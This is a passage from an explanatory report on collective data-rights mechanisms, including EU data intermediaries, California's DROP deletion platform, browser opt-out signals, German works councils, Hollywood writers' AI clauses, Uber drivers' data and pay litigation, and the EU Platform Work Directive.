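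The report also includes a survey of 45 people who ran such projects or worked on related topics. They were generally optimistic about data trusts, but existing projects struggled to perform all the functions in the report's definition, which included collective bargaining, independent trustees and fiduciary duties. The count of 100 initiatives is also weak evidence of success, because it does not show how many people joined, what the initiatives earned or how many have survived.

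The Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, requires companies that offer data intermediation services to register. These companies may charge for connecting people with data users, but they may not use the data for their own profit, and they must run the service through a separate legal entity. By May 2026 the European Commission's register listed 33 providers in eight countries, 22 of them in France and the Netherlands.

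Many of these providers do not represent individuals against powerful companies. One of the two Spanish entries, Beyond the Scope, collects and checks people's employment, tax and debt records for users such as financial companies, according to Spain's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2026). That could speed up the warehouse worker's next credit application but would not help her question the lender's model. Two of the French providers have "DataTrust" in their names, but the name alone does not make them legal trusts.

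The Act also created a voluntary register of data altruism organisations, its term for non-profits that collect donated data for the public good. In May 2025 there was only one, and the Commission had dropped a planned rulebook because of low uptake, as MLex's *Data-altruism rulebook dropped by EU Commission due to low uptake* (2025) reports. That organisation, Datalog, began in Barcelona and uses urban data to work on problems such as energy poverty. It lets researchers use real data on a protected server but not extract it. The diabetes trust could use the same method with its AI developer.

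### Plans to replace the Data Governance Act

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) would repeal the Data Governance Act. The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text from May, would keep a shorter set of rules for intermediaries in the Data Act. Registration would become voluntary, and neutral providers could use it to distinguish themselves. An intermediary could offer other services without setting up a separate company, as long as it kept the functions separate. Public bodies could also fund intermediaries.

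According to the Council's text, the current rules are too strict for providers to earn money sustainably. EDRi (2026) replies that the reason for low uptake was never established, so the reform may address the wrong problem. The register cannot settle this dispute because it may be incomplete. The Council acknowledges weaknesses in the legal definition of an intermediary, so some organisations that do similar work may never have registered.

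EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis* defends compulsory registration as a trust label that authorities can enforce. The argument has merit because the separation rules guard against the conflict of interest that Delacroix and Lawrence see in Balkin's proposal. An intermediary that also sells analytics to lenders has a reason to please them. But strict rules protect few people if hardly any intermediaries can afford to operate under them.

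The Act remains in force until the EU's institutions agree on a replacement. A draft report by two committees of the European Parliament contained its own new rules on data intermediation, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). In October, Ströbele Romero said the camps in Parliament were still far apart on the package. Parliament's negotiations have since paused after disagreements within its largest group, the EPP, according to *Digital Omnibus* by Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' federation.

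### Why uptake has been low

Uncertain law is a good explanation for the lack of legal trusts. Few people would want to become trustees while lawyers disagree about whether trustees can hold the rights, and a trustee who mishandles data could face claims she cannot pay. But cooperatives and intermediaries do not depend on trust law, and they are also rare. Clearer law would probably produce a few more trusts without attracting many members.

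A lack of stable income seems more important. Both British programmes relied on money from the government or a foundation. Suppose the diabetes trust needs €400,000 a year for lawyers, auditors, security and insurance. Members could cover this with €8 each, but many people will not pay for a service whose benefits they cannot see, and some will hope that others pay. If the trust sells data instead, a single €300,000 deal would not cover one year's costs. Selling data would also make the trustees depend on the companies they are supposed to watch. Delacroix and Lawrence raise the possibility of public funding, because trustees might serve the public much as doctors do.

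The evidence on demand is mixed. The "huge" demand that the ODI found came from organisations that wanted to explore sharing data, so it does not show that ordinary people wanted trustees. Delacroix and Lawrence themselves expected that the average person might have little interest in joining. However, thousands of people gave noyb their credit scores for its case against CRIF. People apparently will hand over data when an organisation has a specific target and a plan, but it is much harder to persuade them to do so for "better data governance" in general.

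Weak bargaining power makes the other problems worse. A small trust gets poor terms, so it has little to offer new members and stays small. Delacroix and Lawrence suggest two ways to break this cycle. Large companies could be required to tell their customers about trusts, or the state could enrol people in a publicly funded default trust unless they chose another, much as some countries do with pensions. They warn that the second idea is paternalistic and would need an easy way to opt out. Default enrolment would also be difficult under the GDPR, because valid consent requires a clear affirmative act, which someone enrolled by default has not taken.

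The main obstacles are probably the lack of income and the lack of bargaining power. The Council's reform might help commercial intermediaries financially, but it would do little to give the people whose data they handle more bargaining power.

### Overseeing the system as well as the data

A trust controls data more easily than it controls what an AI system does. The diabetes trust could still use its agreement to require the developer to report how often the model misses a dangerous drop, broken down by age and sex, and to let an independent expert test new versions. The developer has a reason to comply as long as it wants next year's readings. If it no longer needs them, the trustees can sue for breach of the agreement but cannot switch off the model.

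Trustees would have much less influence over the lender that refused the warehouse worker a credit card. She needs the lender more than it needs her, and she probably won't get the card if she withholds her data. Credit agencies also tend to rely on their "legitimate interests" rather than consent, so the right to move data does not apply, and an agency can often refuse to erase a person's data. Delacroix and Lawrence suggest that trustees could instead use their members' rights to information to push credit agencies for more transparency.

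A trust could do more if its members also contributed the results they received, such as prices, scores and refusals. Trustees could then compare these results without the company's cooperation. But a union or consumer organisation could do the same, because the comparison does not require trust law.

Some AI systems work without any data that a trust controls. The agent that haggled over the worker's bicycle used only her advertisement and her replies, so trustees would have had nothing to withhold. They also could not stop a lender from using anonymous statistics to leave her district out of a leaflet campaign.

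## Sending one person's request to hundreds of companies

A data trust has to recruit members, find trustees and negotiate over each use of the data. Someone who only wants companies to delete her data or stop selling it needs none of that. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) has given Californians both rights since January 2020. But to use them, she has to send requests to hundreds of companies, most of which she has never heard of.

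A person has three ways to avoid repeating a request to each company. They can use an authorised agent, which is a person or organisation legally allowed to send data-rights requests for them. Their browser can send a signal to every website they visit. Or they can use a public platform that companies have to check, such as the one California opened in January 2026.

| Method | What she does | Companies it reaches | How she learns the result |
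|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised agent | Gives a mandate | Those the agent contacts | From replies, if companies send any |
| Browser signal | Turns on a setting | Websites she visits in that browser | Usually she doesn't |
| Public platform | Files one request | Every registered data broker | From a status that each broker reports |

### How rarely people used the right to delete

Data brokers collect and sell personal data about people with whom they have no direct relationship. Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* (2026) reports that 145 brokers on California's 2026 register received no deletion requests in 2024, and another 130 received fewer than 100. Together they make up almost half of the roughly 570 registered firms.

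A few brokers reported millions of deletion requests. Cuebiq, which sells location data, counted 26 million in 2024. Its senior vice president said the total included opt-outs that business partners passed on and choices people made through advertising settings. The total is so large mainly because software forwarded the requests, and few people can have written to Cuebiq themselves.

The brokers supplied these numbers, and some may be wrong. *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026), an advisory from CalPrivacy, the state's privacy agency, says that agency staff have seen brokers register with incorrect information.

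The old system was a poor test of whether people wanted their data deleted. At ten minutes per request, writing to 570 brokers would take 95 hours, and some brokers made it harder. Reporters found 35 whose deletion pages were hidden from Google's search results, according to *California's Privacy Delete Button* (Jackson, 2026). LocateSmarter demanded the last four digits of people's Social Security numbers before it would stop selling their data. CalPrivacy (2026) ordered it to pay $116,490 for this and for registering late, although only "a mere handful" of people had asked to opt out. The general counsel of Adstra, a registered broker, suggested to Bloomberg Government that consumers care less about deletion than regulators think, and he or she may be partly right.

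### Authorised agents and Permission Slip

In 2021 Consumer Reports tested whether an agent could do this work. It signed up 124 Californian volunteers and told 21 companies to stop selling the volunteers' data. Twelve companies confirmed for every request that they had stopped selling at least some data. Five replied that they did not sell data, and three did not confirm that they had processed every request. The last company demanded information that Consumer Reports had not collected, so the request went no further.

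Companies that replied took an average of seven business days, much faster than most regulators. But confusing forms and vague replies often left the agent unable to tell its volunteers what had happened. An agent saves people time but can't make a company answer, as noyb found with access requests in Europe. Consumer Reports did have some influence as an organisation that publishes its results. Acxiom, Oracle and two other companies made their opt-out pages easier to use after it contacted them.

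Consumer Reports then launched an app, Permission Slip, in 2022. Users chose companies from a list, and the app asked each company to delete the user's data or stop selling it. According to Consumer Reports' *Permission Slip*, users have submitted nearly 5 million requests. That is a large number for a non-profit's app, but many companies may have refused or ignored the requests.

The app also needed to cover its costs. Consumer Reports added a paid version in October 2024, and in May 2026 it transferred the app to DeleteMe, a company that specialises in removing personal information from the internet. The app is still available, and existing requests continue as before. But people who had trusted a consumer organisation to act for them now deal with a business that depends on demand for data removal. DeleteMe has good reason to send requests efficiently, but less reason to campaign for a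 free public service that would replace some of its work.

### A signal from the browser

Global Privacy Control is a browser setting that, once turned on, sends every website the user visits a request not to sell or share her data. She doesn't need to find each company's form or even know that the company sells data.

In 2025, Consumer Reports and researchers at Wesleyan University tested whether companies obeyed an opt-out signal. With the signal on, and with internet addresses in Los Angeles or Denver, the researchers put items into shopping carts on 40 retailers' websites. They then visited ten publishers' sites and checked whether the adverts reflected what they had viewed. Twelve retailers (30%) appeared to be targeting them despite the signal. The researchers were highly confident about nine and slightly less so about the other three, whose adverts were more generic.

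Four other retailers showed adverts that probably had nothing to do with the visits, and 24 showed none. Those 24 may have obeyed the signal, but some could have sold data without an advert appearing on the ten sites, so the share that ignored the signal might be higher than 30%. Both organisations helped found Global Privacy Control and want stronger enforcement, but their method is simple enough for a sceptic to repeat.

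The signal also doesn't instruct a broker to delete data it already holds, and a browser setting has no effect inside a separate phone app. In October 2026 the ride-hailing company Lyft agreed to pay $1.8 million after California accused it of offering no way to opt out in its app, according to the state Attorney General's *Privacy Rights Can’t Be Left in the Rearview* (2026). California's Opt Me Out Act, signed in October 2025, will require browsers to include a built-in setting that sends an opt-out signal. More people should then use the signal, but the law won't make retailers comply with it.

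### How California's deletion platform works

California passed the Delete Act in 2023 to spare people from writing to every data broker. The Act's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) opened to the public in January 2026, and brokers had to start processing its requests on 1 August. The detailed rules are in the California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025).

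A user first proves that she lives in California through a service that another state agency runs. DROP keeps only the result of this check. Kelley Drye's *Getting Ready to Use the DROP* explains that she then gives her name and date of birth, plus a phone number, an email address or another identifier, such as her phone's advertising ID. An authorised agent may help her once she has passed the residency check, but cannot cancel her request unless she says so.

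DROP converts the identifiers into hashes, which are scrambled codes that are always the same for the same input and are hard to reverse. Hashing gives phone numbers only limited protection, because a computer can hash every possible ten-digit number and look for a match. The rules therefore also forbid brokers from using the lists for anything except handling the requests.

At least once every 45 days, each broker has to download the lists that match the kinds of identifiers it holds. It puts its own records into the same format, so that "Björn O'Connor-López" becomes "bjornoconnorlopez", hashes them, and looks for identical codes. What it must do next depends on what it finds:

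- If one person matches, it deletes everything it holds about her from other sources, including its own inferences. It can keep data that she gave it directly and data that the law exempts, such as public records.
- If several people share the identifier, as a family might share a phone number, it stops selling data about all of them but does not have to delete anything.
- If nobody matches, it keeps the hashed request and checks new data against it before selling them.

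At its next visit, the broker reports one of four results for each request: deleted, exempted, opted out of sale or not found. Users may wait up to 90 days to see the result.

A broker that fails to delete faces a fine of $200 per request per day. Barnes & Thornburg's *California’s DROP Enforcement Phase Is Live* (2026) calculates that ignoring 5,000 matching requests for 45 days could cost $45 million. The fine for failing to register is only $200 a day in total. If unregistered brokers escaped the larger fine, staying unregistered would be much cheaper than ignoring the requests. The law firm thinks companies that should have registered also risk the larger fine.

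### The choice of exact matching

The agency first proposed that a broker should act if more than half of a person's identifiers matched. Critics objected that this would affect people who had made no request, such as others with the same name and address. The final rule requires a complete match. The advertising industry welcomed the change, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Public Comment on Accessible Deletion Mechanism*.

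Exact matching misses people. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Update to Informative Digest* (2025) acknowledges that a difference of one character is enough to prevent a match. One of the lists combines first name, last name, date of birth and postcode. If a broker has each of these right 95% of the time, and errors in one are unrelated to errors in the others, all four will match for only about 81% of people. Someone who has recently moved could easily be among the other 19%, although the broker may still find her by her email address. Users can improve their chances of being matched by adding old email addresses and phone numbers, but they have to know that this helps.

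### Results since August

By late August more than 500,000 people had registered, according to MLex's *Over 500,000 Californians seek to delete personal information from data brokers* (2026). If each of them had contacted all of the roughly 600 registered brokers individually, they would have sent about 300 million requests. By late November the platform had more than 600,000 users, according to Smalley's *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure* (2026). A member of the agency's board put the number of Californians who use the internet at about 35 million in PPC Land's *California's DROP platform hits 242,000 sign-ups in its first 8 weeks*, so the platform's users were still under 2% of that group.

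Safar reports in *California DROP Is Now Enforceable. Are Data Brokers Ready?* that only about 30% of brokers had begun processing requests by CalPrivacy's August board meeting, though they had until mid-September to start. The agency's *DROP FAQ* (2026) says that by early October, 99% of users had data deleted by at least one broker, and 70% had data deleted by at least 100. In November the agency reported an average of more than 200 deletions per user.

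Enforcement has so far concentrated on getting brokers to register. In September a Virginia company agreed to pay $36,400 for registering late and agreed to honour DROP requests, according to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*. None of the fines described here was for ignoring a DROP request. The industry has asked the agency to limit enforcement during the first year, and state lawmakers have passed a bill to shorten the cycle from 45 days to 30, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Steps to Address California’s Intricate DROP Mandates As Data Broker Cases Grow*.

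### Why sign-ups and deletion counts can mislead

A registration shows that someone made a request. The number of deletions that follow depends on how many brokers hold her data, find her in their records, have no exemption and obey the law. Suppose that 600 brokers receive the request and half of them hold her data. If 80% of those find her, 90% of the matches are not exempt, and 95% of the brokers comply, she gets about 205 deletions:

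600 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 205

Suppose instead that 80% of the brokers hold her data but only half of those find her. She again gets 205 deletions. In the first case about 95 brokers still have data about her, and in the second about 275 do. (These percentages are invented.) An average of 200 deletions is therefore good news about the records brokers found, but it is little help in estimating how many they missed.

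Tobin (2026), in *The Fine Print*, adds that the brokers themselves report the deletions. A broker can also correctly report "deleted" while it keeps exempt data and old backups. He wants the agency to publish the totals for each of the four results and for pending requests. Without these totals, outsiders cannot calculate a match rate or see how often brokers claim an exemption. Tobin works for a company that sells a privacy app, but his proposal is reasonable and would take the agency little work, since it already has the data.

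From 2028, brokers must undergo an independent audit every three years. Journalists at CalMatters and The Markup have already started their own check, described in The Markup's *Californians can protect their personal data with one click* (2026). They asked volunteers to request their data from some of the largest brokers before the August deadline and planned to have them ask again afterwards. This tests whether the data are gone, which status reports can't do, although a broker willing to lie about a deletion might also leave data out of its reply.

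### What lets one request reach every broker

If 600,000 people each wrote to 660 brokers, they would send 396 million requests. With DROP, each person files once and each broker connects once, which makes about 600,660 connections. This works because a public register lists which brokers must take part, every request has the same format, and brokers have a legal duty to act and report back.

The register also lets existing requests reach newly registered companies. California had 459 registered brokers in June 2025 and more than 575 by February 2026, according to IAPP's *CalPrivacy unpacks DROP updates on consumer participation, upcoming enforcement*. A broker's first download covers everyone who has already filed, so a fine that forces one company to register can help hundreds of thousands of people. Nobody can send such a request to an unlisted company, and the warehouse worker has no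 list of the people or companies whose AI agents contact her.

DROP does not cover other businesses, such as shops and phone companies, unless they also act as brokers. From January 2027 the CCPA's deletion right will cover data that a business obtained from third parties, according to CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026). Online-only businesses will also have to offer an online method such as a web form, instead of just an email address. This should help people who write to one company, but email may work better for an agent that writes to hundreds, because it can send them all the same message, while every form is different.

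### Deletion does not make a system fair

All three methods work best for a choice that needs no judgement, such as "delete my data" or "do not sell it". A computer can pass on that instruction without knowing anything else about the person. A request such as "treat me fairly" is much harder to send, because someone has to decide what fair treatment would be and compare the system's results with it.

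LocateSmarter's records sometimes included inferences about people, such as whether they were "litigious". A person can use DROP to make a broker erase a label like that, but the broker does not have to recover copies it has already sold. She also can't find out from DROP whether the label was accurate or whether a company turned her away because of it. The agency can't work this out from DROP either, because brokers send it status codes and not the records they delete.

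Deletion can even hinder an investigation. A consumer group checking whether brokers label people in poor districts "litigious" more often would need many people's records, and the people most willing to help may already have had theirs erased. Anyone who suspects unfair treatment should therefore ask a broker for a copy of their data before asking for its deletion.

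## Unions and works councils

A warehouse worker can make data brokers delete their records about her, but to get a better shift she needs someone to negotiate with her employer over how the scheduling software works. Unions and works councils are well placed to do this because they deal with the same employer for years, and in some countries they have a say before the software goes into use. Much of their recent work concerns algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, pay or discipline workers.

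Workers choose whether to join a union, which often covers many employers. A works council represents one workplace, and all the employees there elect it, whether or not they are in a union. German works councils have unusually strong rights over technology, but they exist only where employees set them up.

### How a German works council oversees software

Under co-determination, an employer needs the works council's agreement before making certain decisions. In Germany these include how working hours are distributed and whether to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Labour courts interpret "can monitor" broadly, so the employer needs agreement for any software that records data a manager could use to check on someone, even if nobody intends to. This includes most workplace AI, because it logs who did what and when.

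Suppose the warehouse is in Germany and the employer wants software that predicts absences and moves shifts to cover them.

| Stage | What the works council can do | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Demand an explanation and documents while the employer is still planning | It learns that the software uses past absences |
| Expert advice | Bring in an outside expert at the employer's expense | The expert tests whether people who have been ill get worse shifts |
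| Negotiation | Withhold its agreement | It asks the employer to exclude sick leave |
| Written agreement | Sign rules that bind the employer and cover all employees | The rules list the permitted data and let staff appeal to a manager |
| Review | Check compliance and go to a labour court over breaches | It compares everyone's moved shifts every few months |
| Arbitration | Call in a committee if talks fail | The committee sets the rules |

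The review needs no volunteers because the employer already has everyone's shift records, which a privacy group would have to collect person by person. The agreement should also state which updates require new negotiations, since a supplier may change its software many times after the works council approves it.

Arbitration limits the works council's veto. The employer and the works council send equal numbers of members to an arbitration committee, and a neutral chair has the deciding vote. The committee's decision replaces the missing agreement, so the works council cannot block the software forever, and the employer cannot introduce it by ignoring the council. *German co-determination framework for employers* (2026), by the law firm Covington, advises companies to assess these rights early.

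Works councils cannot veto every use of AI. In January 2024 a Hamburg labour court let a company allow its employees to use ChatGPT through their own browser accounts without the works council's agreement, because the company could not see what employees did there. A works council also cannot veto AI merely because it would replace employees. The council can demand talks about a major change and negotiate severance pay, but the employer decides whether to go ahead.

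Long before generative AI, Deutsche Telekom's works councils had restricted what managers could do with individual call-centre employees' performance data. Those restrictions gave the councils a starting point for negotiating over newer systems. The company also published its own ethical guidelines for AI in 2018. A negotiated agreement protects employees better, because a company can rewrite its own guidelines at any time.

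### The Hollywood writers' AI clauses

American unions have no comparable veto. An employer usually has to bargain over pay and working conditions, but if talks reach a deadlock it can generally impose its last offer. The union's main weapon is then a strike. The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. The contract that ended the strike ran until 1 May 2026 and included these rules:

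- Studios could not treat AI-generated text as a writer's work or as source material, which might otherwise have reduced the human writer's pay or credit.
- They had to tell a writer if any material they handed over came from AI.
- Writers could use AI if the studio agreed, but the studio could not require them to.
- Studios had to meet the Guild at least twice a year, if it asked, to discuss their use of generative AI.

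The contract left open whether studios could train AI on writers' scripts. The Guild only reserved its right to argue that they could not.

These clauses cover who gets paid and credited, which a German works council's right over monitoring technology does not. But the Guild had to wait for its old contract to expire and then strike for almost five months, whereas a works council can object each time the employer proposes a new system. The writers' rules also depend on honest disclosure, because a writer who receives an AI-written outline under a producer's name would have trouble proving where it came from.

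### How much works councils know about AI

Krzywdzinski and Wotschack (2026), in *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace*, surveyed German companies with works councils, 385 in 2024 and 440 in 2025. They interviewed a manager at each company, as well as 224 works council members in the first year and 233 in the second. The share of companies using AI in regular operation rose from 50% to 62%.

In 2025, 53% of works councils were involved in introducing new technology and 44% in monitoring its use. Only 35% were involved in planning, when companies make many of the important design decisions. About half reported a lack of involvement and often had to fight for rights they already have by law.

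| Works council members' answers about AI | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Management gives us enough information to understand it | 25% | 37% |
| We have enough opportunities for training | 42% | 57% |
| We have taken no steps to build expertise | 70% | 51% |
| We have used our right to a company-funded expert | 16% | 17% |
| We disagree with management about what counts as AI | 22% | 28% |

Critics who say that employee representatives lack technical expertise are therefore largely right, although the situation is improving. The use of outside experts has hardly changed, even though the law has presumed since 2021 that a works council needs one to assess AI. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack suggest that the cost of these experts may explain some of the disputes over what counts as AI. An employer has a reason to call a new product ordinary software if it would have to pay for an expert to assess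 it as AI.

The number of companies with a specific AI agreement rose from 4 to 31. Among the 160 companies that took part in both years, it rose from 2 to 12, so the increase was not only due to a different sample. But 31 is only about 13% of the 233 works councils interviewed in 2025. Some of the others have general agreements on IT systems, which may also cover AI.

The surveys record practice but cannot show what works councils achieve. They excluded companies with fewer than 50 employees and companies without a works council, so there is no comparison group. An AI agreement may also be well written but change very little in practice.

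### A works council facing a delivery app

*Algorithmic Management in the Food Delivery Sector* is a case study of one large German delivery company, based on 14 interviews with 11 people in 2022 and 2023. The company's app assigned orders, planned routes and tracked the couriers. The works council wanted a say in how often the app recorded couriers' locations, but it could not predict the effect of longer intervals, and one member spoke of "poking around in the dark". Less frequent tracking would give couriers more privacy, but the software might then send them worse orders.

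Management was slow to explain the app. The works council hired an outside IT expert and took disputes to the labour court and arbitration. Some members also used their programming skills to work out how the app behaved.

The researchers found no evidence that the app automatically punished slow couriers. The works council suspected that managers used the data in staff appraisals, which the researchers could not rule out. One courier feared that the app kept a profile of him and would give him unattractive orders if he became "rebellious". He also thought that some colleagues avoided criticising the company. Uncertainty about the app may therefore have discouraged couriers from speaking up, even if the app never punished them.

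The works council had more success trading its consent for concessions. A delivery company needs to update its app often, and a works council that delays an update can demand something else in return for its approval. Couriers generally cared more about bikes, pay and the distribution of shifts than about the algorithm. This kind of bargaining is effective, but it is unreliable as oversight because a works council might accept a bad algorithm in exchange for better bikes. The case study covers one company with hostile labour relations, so it cannot show how common these problems are.

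### What happened when factories installed robots

The best evidence on the effects of works councils concerns industrial robots. In *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025) studied German plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. They matched production workers in these plants with similar workers in plants that had never used robots. Each pair worked in the same industry, and either both plants had a works council or neither did. The researchers followed 17,721 workers in 718 plants from four years before the robots arrived until three years after.

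Their method, difference-in-differences, compares how two groups change over time. They used it for plants with and without works councils and then compared the results. Suppose that 92% of workers in robot-using plants with a works council still work there three years later, compared with 88% of their counterparts in plants without robots. If both figures are 88% where there is no works council, robots raised retention by four percentage points with a works council and by nothing without one. (These percentages are invented.)

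The actual effect was also about four points, and the researchers found no such increase in plants without works councils. This is a substantial effect, since an average of 12% of workers had left their plant after three years. Workers aged 55 and over gained most in overall employment, and were about two points more likely to have a job somewhere if their plant had a works council. Wages were about 3.5% higher among workers doing routine manual tasks, mainly because works councils prevented pay cuts.

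Works councils improved retention only where employers could easily find replacements. Where labour was scarce, companies kept their workers anyway.

Plants with works councils tend to be larger and more productive than those without, and they may differ in ways the researchers could not measure. The study therefore assumes that, without robots, retention would have followed similar trends in both groups. The researchers checked retention trends in the years before robot adoption and accounted for plant size and other investments, so the retention result is fairly solid evidence of an effect.

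Findeisen and colleagues' findings on training and productivity are weaker. While plants were installing robots, the share of workers receiving training was 14.5 percentage points higher where there was a works council. Afterwards, output per worker was about 30% higher in those plants than in similar ones without a works council. But each comparison involves fewer than 300 plants, and the researchers describe the results as patterns, not causal effects. Better-managed plants might have been more likely to train workers, be productive and have a works council.

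### Do works councils slow companies down?

Employers often worry that works councils stop or delay automation. Findeisen and colleagues found no systematic difference between plants with and without works councils in how likely they were to use robots or adopt them for the first time, so works councils probably do not commonly stop companies from automating. However, the comparison is descriptive and does not measure how long negotiations took. The delivery company's works council did deliberately delay software.

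A delay can also be worthwhile if the talks improve the system. Milanez's *Exploring win‑win outcomes of algorithmic management* (2025), a study for the OECD, reports a laboratory experiment in which workers at three German manufacturers used a simulated algorithmic management system whose settings affected both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives then discussed the system's design and agreed on a version that they believed would keep the productivity gains and improve job quality.

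The experiment shows that such an agreement is possible, but not that real negotiations usually lead to one. The participants judged the outcome themselves, and nobody had to live with the system for a year. Companies that volunteer for a study of consultation may get on better with their works councils than the delivery company did. Milanez recommends repeating the experiment with more participants and in other sectors and countries.

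The robot results probably partly apply to AI. If AI makes some employees redundant, a works council can use the same powers over dismissals and the same influence on retraining, and employers will again have less reason to keep people who are easy to replace. But scheduling software can change overnight without warehouse workers noticing, whereas a robot is visible and a company usually installs it once. The study measured whether people kept their jobs and pay, so it doesn't show whether a works council would spot an algorithm that treats sick employees unfairly.

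### How Uber drivers pooled their records

Works councils are little help to people whom a company treats as self-employed. The Dutch union FNV tried to get all Uber drivers recognised as employees, so that the taxi industry's collective agreement would cover them. A court agreed in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that decision in January 2026 because a driver's status depends on individual circumstances (Dutch News, *Uber drivers may or may not be employees, appeal court rules*, 2026). FNV could not claim to speak for all drivers, since some had supported Uber in the case and considered themselves independent entrepreneurs (Eurofound, *Uber ruling Dutch court rejects blanket employee status for drivers*, 2026).

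Drivers can still use data protection law, which covers them whatever their employment status. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit founded by the former Uber driver James Farrar, helps them ask Uber for their records, which can include the time, distance and pay of every trip. Analysts then put the files into a common format and compare them, looking for patterns that one driver's records would not show.

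Reuben Binns and colleagues at Oxford University worked with drivers and union organisers to analyse 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers. In 2023, Uber introduced "dynamic pricing", which adjusts fares and pay to demand. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) compares the periods before and after the change. Afterwards, Uber kept a larger share of fares, drivers waited longer for jobs, and their pay became less predictable and more unequal. Average hourly pay stagnated and fell in real terms, according to Digital Watch's *Legal action targets Uber AI pay model*.

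The study's 258 volunteers averaged about 5,800 trips each, far more than any of them could have compared by hand. But they are a tiny share of Britain's Uber drivers, and drivers unhappy with their pay may be more likely to take part. A comparison over time cannot fully separate the effect of the new pricing from other changes, such as more drivers competing for the same passengers. The study is strong evidence that these drivers' conditions got worse, but weaker evidence of how much the algorithm contributed.

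### Court orders and the lawsuit over dynamic pay

Getting the records has often required a lawsuit. Worker Info Exchange supported members of the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) in the Amsterdam cases against Uber and Ola. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre calls Worker Info Exchange a data trust in *The Netherlands Uber Ola found to violate drivers rights including by unfair* (2023), but in these cases it acted as a litigation group.

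In April 2023 the Court of Appeal ordered the companies to disclose data and held that they could not use trade secrets as a reason to withhold information needed to explain an algorithm's decisions. Uber did not fully comply. In October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties over the dismissal of two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Each further day of non-compliance would cost €4,000, or about €1.5 million a year, which a company of Uber's size can easily afford. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply with* reports that the judge questioned whether Uber was deliberately withholding information to protect its business interests.

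Worker Info Exchange now wants to change the pay system itself. In November 2025 its Dutch sister foundation, WIE International, demanded that Uber stop using dynamic pay. The European Trade Union Confederation is cooperating on the case and says it could affect 100,000 drivers in the UK alone (*Court case against Uber for unfair pay set by AI algorithm*, 2025). WIE International sued Uber in Amsterdam in September 2026 on behalf of drivers in seven countries, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay as UK drivers claim £5,300*. The £5,300 in the headline is the drivers' own estimate of how much less they earn per year.

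The foundation argues that Uber sets pay and allocates work solely by automated means, and that it unlawfully trained the algorithm on drivers' past data. MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers in UK* (2026) reports that Uber rejects the allegations. Drivers can join by signing WIE International's *Participation Agreement*. Their signatures may help the foundation meet the Dutch requirement for enough support within the group, because a court can check whether the signatories drove for Uber.

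### The fine for blocking drivers' accounts

Drivers have also won a large case without a union or a lawsuit. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of 171 Uber drivers. The Dutch authority took over the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the Dutch authority fined Uber €824.99 million in August 2026 for automatically blocking drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 because of suspected fraud or low ratings.

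The same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million for poor information and €290 million for sending data outside the EU, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The total is about €1.1 billion, but none of it goes to the drivers.

Uber has appealed against the latest fine. It said that the fraud suspensions were usually short and that it had never automated permanent deactivations, according to the Reuters report published by Euronext, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million automating driver suspensions*. The EDPB notes that Uber has stopped the practices the authority objected to. This change could protect far more drivers than the 171 who complained, but it came too late for those who lost income during the six-year case.

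### The Platform Work Directive

The EU adopted the Platform Work Directive in 2024 to give people who work through apps clearer rights, so that they would not have to establish them case by case. About 43 million people in the EU do such work. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, and The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) describe its main rules on algorithmic management:

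- Platforms must tell workers about the automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about them.
- Only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss someone.
- Workers can have a human review important decisions and can contest them.
- Platforms must consult workers' representatives before changing these systems.
- Workers must have a private channel for communicating and organising.

The directive also bans platforms from processing data about workers' emotional or psychological state. A platform with more than 250 workers in a country must pay reasonable costs for an expert to help the workers' representatives. German works councils already have a similar right but seldom use it, so platform workers' representatives may also need help finding a suitable expert.

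In 2020, in a case that Italian unions brought against Deliveroo, a court in Bologna ruled that the company's system unlawfully gave riders less access to shifts if they had missed work, even when they had been ill or on strike. If Deliveroo had consulted the riders' representatives about this rule beforehand, they could have objected before any rider lost a shift. But a platform only has to consult representatives, not obtain their agreement, so Deliveroo could have applied the rule anyway.

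The consultation rules cover representatives of employees, while many of the rights over automated decisions also apply to self-employed people, so employment status still matters. The directive presumes that someone is an employee if the platform controls the work, and the platform has to prove otherwise. Parekh and Bell's *EU Platform Work Directive*, written for employers, describes this presumption and the stricter rules on automated monitoring as a source of uncertainty.

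Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. All but four missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026).

| Progress by the deadline | Countries |
|---|---|
| Met it | Estonia, Italy, Lithuania, Slovakia |
| Had carried out parts of the directive | Bulgaria, Czechia, Sweden |
| Already had laws on platform workers' employment status | Cyprus, Malta |
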